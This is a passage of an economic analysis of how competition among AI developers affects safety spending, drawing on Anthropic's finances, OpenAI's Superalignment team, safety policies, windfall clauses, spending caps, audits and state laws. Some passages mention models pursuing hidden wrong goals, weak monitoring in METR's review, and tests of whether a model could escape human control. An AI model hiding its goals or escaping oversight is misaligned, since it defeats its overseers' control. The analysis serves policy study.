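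Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of the year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, was about 85 percent. Of every $100 in revenue, about $15 went on serving customers and at least $40 on other compute, mainly for research on future models. Staff and other running costs took about $35, and share-based pay and donations took $14. These costs total $104, which is more than the revenue, so Anthropic made an operating loss.

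The $40 is 73 percent of all compute spending, the same share that Gan found in one frontier laboratory's accounts. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone. Sacra's figures imply only $8.9 billion for compute of every kind, so Kahn's number may include other research costs.)

Much of that 85 percent isn't rent, because a developer has to pay for research to stay in the market. If it stopped, it would probably lose its customers within a few releases, largely because its rivals do research too. If every developer halved its research at once, each might keep its customers and earn a good deal more. Some of the research spending is therefore dissipation for the industry as a whole, though it also produces better models.

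OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made no profit in 2025: it spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion in revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an essay on AI firms' accounts, takes these figures from a financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Epoch AI, a research institute, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion that year and took in $4.5 billion in revenue, with a gross margin of 40 percent. In the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. A developer can apparently go from heavy losses to roughly breaking even within a year while still competing.

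### Falling prices and customers who switch

In contest models, rents disappear faster when rivals can easily overturn a lead. Sacra reports that many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. One customer, Spellbook, reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This pattern resembles the iterated incumbency contest, in which each round gives the challenger another chance.

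Prices are falling as well. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15. They would probably have bought less, so the real loss was smaller. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply, and Chinese developers offer open-weight models that cost less to run.

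So far, demand has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. The company blames most of the fall in its margin on expensive compute bought at short notice because demand was higher than expected. Price cuts over a single quarter, while demand is growing this fast, are therefore weak evidence that competition is using up Anthropic's rents.

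### What suppliers and chipmakers take

Developers also lose rent to the firms that sell them compute. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, and OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers. Most of that money covered Microsoft's own costs for buildings, electricity and chips, and so was not rent. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre.

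Chipmakers keep more of their revenue as profit. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported a net profit of $72.9 billion for the year to January 2025, or 56% of its $130.5 billion revenue. Some of that profit is a return on years of earlier research, but some comes from AI developers bidding against each other for scarce chips. This bidding transfers money from developers to chipmakers, which isn't a waste for society as a whole, but developers can no longer spend that money on safety tests.

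When compute is scarce, the premium for getting it at short notice moves profit from developer to supplier. Anthropic says such compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts, which it normally signs 12 to 18 months ahead. If the premium were 50 percent (an invented figure), it would make up $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion for short-notice compute, equal to about two thirds of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

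### Racing or investing?

Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur half of these costs before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. A firm that loses the race can still use its data centres, so this sum doesn't measure how much money competition uses up.

One way to tell spending driven by competition from ordinary investment is to ask what a developer would buy if it had no rivals. It would still want enough chips to serve its customers, but it might run fewer experiments, or run them later on cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of models. Rivals that work in secret must repeat some of each other's experiments. This repetition is about the clearest case in the industry of money wasted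 through competition, though nobody outside the firms can count the repeated experiments.

The firms' financing is better evidence of what investors expect. Investors who expected the race to consume all the rents would value a developer at little more than the money put into it. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, when it had raised roughly $125 billion in total, so they evidently expect it to keep large rents. They may be wrong, and investors in a trailing developer may be less hopeful. But the best-documented case does not fit the conjecture that investors would hold back money because they foresee a ruinous race.

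Anthropic has hardly needed to spend what investors gave it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It is hard to argue that such a company lacks the money to test its models.

### How much of this goes to safety

Sacra's breakdown of Anthropic's spending has no separate line for safety. Epoch AI sorts AI firms' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, so an experiment on detecting deception would fall into the same category as one on making a model better at programming. We can't tell from these breakdowns whether Anthropic's safety budget rose or fell while its revenue more than tripled.

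We can still work out what a given safety budget would cost. In Gan's reference case, a laboratory gives 5 percent of its compute to safety. For Anthropic, that would have come to about $0.5 billion in the third quarter. Doubling it would have cost another $0.5 billion, less than the quarter's price cuts. A fifth of all compute would have cost $2.0 billion, compared with an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion. (These are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic spends.)

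However, the money might not buy chips quickly enough. Anthropic had to pay a premium for extra capacity just to meet customer demand. In the short run, a safety team gets more chips mainly if another team gives them up, so it competes for them mainly with the capability team at its own firm.

In the best-known case, OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment in 2023 and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company had secured. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

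The team's shortage of resources is closer to the incentive route than the budget route. OpenAI had plenty of backing from Microsoft and was adding compute quickly, but it gave the chips to other work because it expected more from them there. OpenAI might also have lost confidence in the team's research, or in its leaders, after the failed attempt in late 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. One of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, had been on the board that voted to remove him.

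Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told *Fortune* that August that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had also dropped, from about 30 to about 16. The count leaves out people who do other safety work, such as handling everyday misuse. Kokotajlo described people giving up one by one rather than being laid off to save money.

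### Testing in days instead of months

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. People familiar with the tests told Criddle that the tests had become less thorough, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

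The explanation may be partly right. A computer can run tests in an afternoon that would take people weeks. But automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. If OpenAI had kept the longer test period and added the automated tests, it would have learned more about o3 but released it later.

This is the strongest evidence here for the incentive route. OpenAI had announced an investment round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks before the report, so it wasn't short of money when testers had only days. But the report doesn't establish that a particular rival's release caused the cut, and a firm without rivals might also hurry to satisfy its customers. It would help to know whether test periods lengthened again when competitors were further behind.

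Anthropic may soon face a similar choice about its own research. In November it told investors that its models might "imminently" speed up AI development enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, and eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold. It is considering requiring people to review and approve some research tasks that its models now do automatically, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

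Anthropic could easily afford the reviewers' wages, but the delay would do it more harm. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, automated AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, requiring human approval would slow the work that Anthropic expects to decide the race. If Anthropic adopts and keeps a strict approval rule while its rivals have none, that would be evidence against the view that competition weakens safety through firms' incentives.

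### Permission to match a careless rival

Some developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

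Anthropic had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the risk.

The argument is the same as in Polborn's model, where a player gains nothing by being careful once another player has created the danger. It is convincing for some risks. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second developer prevents little harm by refusing to offer one. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each careless firm adds accidents of its own.

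If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. The conditions in OpenAI's version should slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. None of this involves a shortage of money, and the clauses fit the incentive route. But they only permit a firm to loosen its safeguards, and a firm that never uses its clause has not lowered its safety.

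### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this system. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, the new policy replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Some of the old safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

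Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would lead frontier development, and the world might be no safer. Kaplan's statement is unusually direct evidence that competitors' speed changed a developer's safety policy.

Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round twelve days before the new policy took effect, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. With more money, it would still have faced the same rivals, but a rule that applied to all AI firms would have removed the reason Kaplan gave.

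*TIME* also reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team's lead limits how safe it can be. Under such a promise, Anthropic doesn't have to wait if the race is close. The policy has had a separate appendix on competitors since then, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes one.

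The budget route would require that Anthropic couldn't pay for the old safeguards, and neither Kaplan's explanation nor the company's finances suggest that. Anthropic could have wanted to drop an expensive promise anyway and used competition as an excuse. This is difficult to rule out, because a firm that puts profit first and a firm that fears careless rivals would both have made the change. But either motive would fit the incentive route, since in both cases the company is trying not to fall behind.

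It is also possible that the old policy required something nobody knew how to do. A firm can't buy a reliable method of controlling its models if no one has invented one. In that case a pause might have lasted for years, and Anthropic would have lost much more from it than it expected when it made the promise.

### Rich firms with unproven safeguards

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the results of Anthropic's safety work in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

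METR judged Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had over $120 billion in cash and short-term investments and could have paid for much more monitoring, so a lack of money can't easily explain its weak safeguards. Competition may not explain them either, because detecting whether a model is hiding its goals is an unsolved scientific problem that a monopolist would also face. A race does make the problem worse by leaving less time to solve it, as in Gan's model. METR judged the quality of Anthropic's evidence but not how hard the company had tried to get it.

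### When safety wins customers and when it loses them

Safety can also help a firm compete. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe have set it apart from other developers, and describes an employee named Coxon who joined for its safety reputation. Such a reputation attracts both researchers and customers. Coxon later left and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

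Anthropic also sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is available only to approved customers for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic might have had to restrict both if it had no safeguards it trusted. If so, the safeguards pay for themselves, and competition gives Anthropic no reason to remove them.

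Buyers don't yet reward every kind of safety. Catalini and colleagues expected buyers to pay more for work with tamper-proof records of which model produced it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can verify which model produced a piece of work without revealing the model's inner workings. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

Other precautions cost sales. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It would lose that revenue if it caught and removed them all, though some of them broke commercial rules that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic also refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that, according to the company,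 the government's response could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

The refusal is evidence against a simple version of the incentive route, in which a firm gives up every precaution that costs it business. It is consistent with the budget route, because a company with fast-growing revenue can afford to lose a large customer on principle, while a company close to bankruptcy might have given in. But the restriction on use cost Anthropic revenue without delaying its next model, whereas a test period delays a model's release.

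Chinese developers are a harder case for both routes. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers provided a safety report for only 3.6 percent. Several Chinese firms then began to do more within a few weeks. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders. DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced its newest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

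These firms did more for safety while competing hard and charging low prices. Thorbecke attributes this to the debate abroad and pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for AI legislation. The firms may be preparing for spending that the law will soon require. Reports and outside tests also cost little compared with training a model, so even a firm with thin margins can afford them. Moonshot gave up some capability, so its decision is better evidence of a real sacrifice.

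### When the bills come due

Most of the decisions above point to the incentive route, but nearly all come from firms with money to spend. The budget route would show up first in a firm whose revenue fell short of expectations while its costs stayed fixed, and AI developers are taking on fixed costs quickly. Tully examined about $630 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure deals and found that the company can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave or reduce their use with little or no notice.

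Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its contracts in the 12 months from October 2026. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. If revenue stayed at that rate, the contracts would take 87% of it, compared with the 58% that compute took in the third quarter. If staff and other running costs still took about 35%, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic's costs would exceed its revenue by about $18 billion a year, before counting employees' pay in shares.

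With $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic could cover a shortfall of that size for several years. But its bills are growing, and between October 2027 and the end of 2030 the contracts average about $116 billion a year, well above current revenue. The danger is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because some of the money buys chips that will last beyond the year Anthropic pays for them. Revenue also grew by 47 percent in the latest quarter, so a sudden stop in growth is unlikely.

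If it did happen, Posner's argument about rents that have turned into fixed costs would apply. The developer couldn't save much on compute it had already contracted to buy, but it could move chips from research to paying customers or cut staff. Discretionary safety research would be an obvious place to cut.

Share prices could create the pressure sooner. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both face pressure to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Madsen found that airlines had more accidents when their results were close to their profit goals. A listed AI developer would have a goal to meet every quarter.

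Anthropic's governance makes it easier for managers to resist investors who want safety research cut. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders will control just over half of the shareholder votes on most other matters. But these arrangements don't slow down rivals or provide money to pay suppliers.

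## Rules that change the contest or bind every firm to safety

Anthropic's trust can protect safety research at one company, but it can't stop a rival from racing. A rule for the whole industry might make the contest cheaper, so that firms keep more of the prize and have more to spend on safety if they choose. Or it might require the safety work itself, however little money the race leaves them. (The worked examples again use invented amounts, in millions of dollars.)

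### Sharing the prize

In the raffle with r = 1, three firms spend 60 competing for a prize of 90, and each expects to keep 10. Suppose a rule divides half of the prize equally among them, whoever wins. Each firm collects 15, and they compete only for the other 45. They spend 30 in total, and each expects to keep 20.

Firms also have less reason to rush when there is less to win. One variation of Gan's model of three racing laboratories is mathematically equivalent to splitting half of the commercial prize equally among them. The laboratories cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent, although none of them gives a larger share of its compute to safety.

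The effect of pooling depends on what the firms share. If they pool half of their profits after paying for the race, instead of half of the prize, they spend 45 rather than 30, because each passes some of its costs on to the others. Pooling profits would not help with the two firms that were racing to launch first. It halves the 30 that the leader gains over its rival, but it also halves what the leader loses, relative to its rival, for each month of testing it skips, so the leader still skips six months.

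Someone must also decide which firms get a share. If any newcomer could claim an equal share after paying an entry cost of 10, two more firms would join, making five, and together they would spend 86 of the 90 on racing and entering.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal for giving up part of the prize. AI firms would sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of world output in a year. In the illustrative schedule, a firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything beyond. A firm that made $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit. Apple would have owed nothing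 in 2018, when its profit was about 0.06 percent of world output.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the wealth from AI and help people who lose their jobs to it, but the clause would also affect a race. If the winner had to give away half of the 90, and firms placed no value on the donations, they would compete for 45 and spend 30, as they do when they share the prize. But each would expect to keep only 5, because half of the prize would go to charity. So the clause weakens the incentive to race but leaves firms with less money for safety. If the winner gave away only a tenth, race spending would fall from 60 to 54.

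*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's safety can be no greater than its lead divided by its enmity towards rivals. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and causes a disaster half the time. If every firm pledges half of its winnings to causes that it values 80 percent as much as its own money, losing becomes less painful, because part of the prize goes to something the loser cares about. Enmity in effect drops to 0.33, and the leader's safety rises to 0.9. The leader gives up a tenth of the prize's value but is nearly twice as likely to enjoy the rest, so it gains by signing.

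In this model, firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. It takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no firm gives up anything alone. The result depends on firms liking the causes that receive the money, and Bova and colleagues note that whether they do depends on who chooses those causes.

The winner would have a strong reason to break its promise. In a 2020 critique in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that a firm making $11 trillion a year in profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, such a firm would owe about $1.7 trillion in 2060, so it would spend less than Leike suggested. The legal fight could still use up a lot of rent. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis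 of English law, adds that judges might find a future windfall too speculative to award damages for. A developer could also sell its technology to a buyer who never signed the clause.

### Fewer competitors

If two of the three firms merge, race spending falls from 60 to 45 and each remaining firm expects to keep 22.5. The merging firms together expected 20 before, so they gain only 2.5, while their rival gains 12.5. Each firm would therefore prefer the other two to merge. A government that refused to license a third firm would reduce race spending by the same amount.

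In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, consolidation also makes AGI less dangerous, whereas limits on compute and other resources help only if there are many firms. Dziuda therefore suggested to UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the simplified example from earlier, giving five firms more resources raises the risk of disaster, but also cutting their number to two lowers it from 26.7 to 21.4 percent.

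Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help, even though it adds a competitor. In the simplified example, two private firms with scarce resources run a risk of 23.9 percent. A third private firm would raise it to 25.0 percent. A public project of the same size that puts only a tenth of its resources into speed lowers the risk to 21.7 percent, because it sometimes wins. The private firms hurry slightly more than they would without it. They slow down only if they expect to benefit when the public project succeeds, for instance because the government shares the technology.

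The public project must also stay cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they believed their country would otherwise fall behind a rival.

### Caps on spending

A government could also cap what each firm spends on the race, perhaps by limiting the compute it uses for training. When two equal firms compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, a cap of 30 each cuts their total spending from an average of 100 to 60.

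Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a cap can instead raise total spending when competitors are unequal. Without a cap, the two firms that value the prize at 100 and 80 together spend 72 on average, partly because the weaker firm stays out one time in five. A cap of 39 prevents the stronger firm from outspending its rival, so the weaker firm can get an even chance at the prize by spending 39. Both firms then always spend 39, which raises their total to 78. The stronger firm's expected profit falls from 20 to 11, while the weaker firm's rises from zero to 1.

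In this example, any cap between 36 and 40 raises total spending. A cap below 36 lowers it, and one between 40 and 80 makes no difference on average. A regulator would need to know roughly what the prize is worth to the weaker firm, and a cap set slightly too high would reduce the profit of the only firm that was making one.

### Whether firms would spend the savings on safety

None of these rules requires a firm to put its savings into safety. Two firms that keep 22.5 each could pay it to shareholders or save it for the next race. Anthropic had over $120 billion when METR found its safety evidence inadequate, so another few billion from a cheaper race probably would not have made much difference.

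Extra profit probably helps in narrower circumstances. Small airlines had fewer accidents after good years, and banks that expected large future profits took fewer risks because they would have lost those profits if they failed. But a firm that receives its share of the prize whatever it does has nothing to lose by being careless. A sharing rule would work better if firms forfeited their guaranteed 15 when they failed a safety inspection, because each would then have reason to spend up to 15 on passing.

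*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme for firms that would take part of the surplus from the race and put it into safety research. The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which competitors race when the prize falls within a certain range, even though they expect to end up worse off. Faster progress in safety narrows that range and could eventually eliminate it. But the scheme would have nothing to collect if the race had already used up the surplus.

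### A safety cost that every firm must pay

In the earlier raffle for 90 with an entry cost of 10, three firms enter, spend 60 on the race and 30 on entering, and make no profit, so nothing is left for safety. If a rule barred firms from selling an agent unless they had spent 12.5 on safety, entry and safety together would cost each firm 22.5. With three firms, each would earn only 10 from the race, so one would drop out. The remaining two would earn 22.5 each, which just covers that cost.

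| Safety cost for each firm | Firms | Race spending | Entry costs | Safety spending | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 12.5 | 2 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 65 |

When each firm must spend 12.5 on safety, the industry spends 25 in total, although no rent remains. The money comes from lower spending on the race and from the entry cost that the third firm no longer pays. So a race can use up its entire prize and still leave money for safety, provided that no firm can avoid the safety cost.

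If a slightly stricter rule made each firm spend 15, only one could survive, and total safety spending would fall from 25 to 15. There would be no race, but customers would face a monopoly. The change is so large because the example has few firms and a cost that doesn't depend on their size. A requirement proportional to sales would be easier on small firms.

The rule also has to reach every competitor. If one foreign firm is exempt, only one complying firm can survive alongside it. Safety spending then drops from 25 to 12.5, and the exempt firm makes a profit of 12.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond the borders of one state. A country can protect its own market by applying the rule to everyone who sells there, but foreign firms could still develop dangerous systems elsewhere.

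### Racing faster under a safety rule

A rule about safety spending doesn't limit how fast firms develop AI. In Gan's model, laboratories that must give 25 percent of their compute to safety respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The model probably exaggerates how much a real firm would speed up, because its laboratories care only about the prize at the end and can manage without customers. Within the model, requiring five times as much safety compute still leaves a 54 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the 49 percent from dividing half of the prize.

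Gan also considers *open publication*, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each takes the whole danger into account because its research speeds up all of them. They therefore slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

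Open publication could also create a shortage of money. Investors who expect a developer to keep large rents would probably fund much less research, including safety research, if every rival got the results for free. The model leaves this out because its compute grows regardless of what the laboratories do.

A firm that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this fall is 27 percent of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, however, the others slow down after a small cut by one laboratory only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory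 keeps even when it loses, and they speed up if the prize is small.

### Audits, liability and insurance

In the earlier example, a firm that secretly skips its required safety work saves 12.5. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be at least 50 to deter cheating, and a firm that has just lost a race may not have 50.

Audits can make cheating more likely to be caught, but only if the auditors are strict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from others who undercut them. Both writers work for audit firms and could gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals. Still, the New York garages behaved much as the writers fear, passing more cars when they had more competitors.

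An auditor's fee is probably the smaller part of what an audit costs a developer. Suppose a careful auditor charges 2 and finds a fault that delays a release by a month, which costs the developer another 30. The developer would rather pay 10 to a lax auditor who would miss the fault. A regulator could remove this incentive by choosing the auditor and paying the fee from a charge on all developers.

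Liability deters a firm much less when the firm can't pay compensation, but compulsory insurance can restore the deterrent. In Choi and colleagues' example, an untested agent had a 20 percent chance of causing 450 in compensation. An insurer that knew nobody had tested the agent would charge even a poor firm at least 90. The firm expects to earn 80 from the launch, so a premium of 90 would leave it with an expected loss of 10, the same as for a firm that could pay the compensation itself. Firms that could pay still raced in that example, so insurance would not have been enough to stop the race.

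An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor, because it pays when something goes wrong. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggested that developers could form a *mutual*, an insurance company that its customers own. Through it, they would set minimum standards, share safety research and police each other, which they would have good reason to do because they would pay for each other's accidents. But a catastrophe large enough to ruin the members would ruin their insurer too, so a mutual suits ordinary accidents better than a hazard they all share.

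### The White House Accord and three state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up a team to make sure its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the Accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

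In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still lower the danger by making safety work more productive, but the laboratories would then race faster, which would undo 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but standards for the companies' controls are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to check against.

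Three states have passed laws that bind developers. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes them as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table gives their status in early December 2026. Its dates and duties come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

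| Law | Status | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration has opened | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

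None of these laws preserves rents. They require some safety spending, but mostly on documents and reports. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later rules, which makes sense while nobody knows which practices work. Meanwhile, firms largely decide how much testing to do. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

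The penalties are also small compared with what the largest firms earn. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A firm that obeys the law probably does so to protect its reputation or because it fears stricter rules later.

Firms will find it harder to treat Illinois's audits as a formality if the auditors are competent. But Congress might overrule all three states. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would come closest to the requirement in the worked example, because a firm that failed the tests could not sell its product.

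### Whether safety rules protect the leading firms

Critics suspect that the leading developers want safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models weaken their commercial advantage. In July 2026 Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of rejecting a ban on open-weight models while trying to outlaw whatever makes them good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and it did not sign an open letter defending them, though OpenAI and Google eventually did. But Nvidia, which organized the letter, has its own interest in selling chips to as many developers as possible.

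The worked example partly supports the critics. A required safety cost of 5 drives out the third firm and leaves the other two with a profit of 7.5 each, up from zero. Together they would be willing to spend up to 15 lobbying for such a rule, which is the kind of spending Tullock described in 1967. They would gain nothing from a requirement of 12.5. Leading firms may therefore favour a rule that is just strict enough to remove a rival.

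Bueno de Mesquita offered another explanation to UChicago Harris. Firms may want rules for the whole industry because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This motive is also self-interested, but the rules make everyone safer. Each of the three invoice firms would have preferred to test for eight weeks if the others had to as well.

The two motives are hard to tell apart from what firms ask for. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These rules would delay OpenAI's own models, which fits Bueno de Mesquita's explanation, but they might also cost a small rival a much larger share of its revenue. Large firms don't always lobby for more regulation, and another expert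 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected the race to increase lobbying for deregulation.

The content of a rule is a better guide to its effects than the motives of its supporters. New York's framework and reporting duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't keep small firms out. A ban on open-weight models would mainly restrict the leaders' competitors and do little to slow the leaders. Even a fair rule may reduce the number of firms, as the required cost of 12.5 does. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that fewer firms make AGI safer, that reduction could be worth accepting for the most dangerous systems. For invoice agents, where the likely harm is a wrong payment or a data leak, customers would probably lose more than they gained from having fewer sellers.

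## Agreements to slow down together

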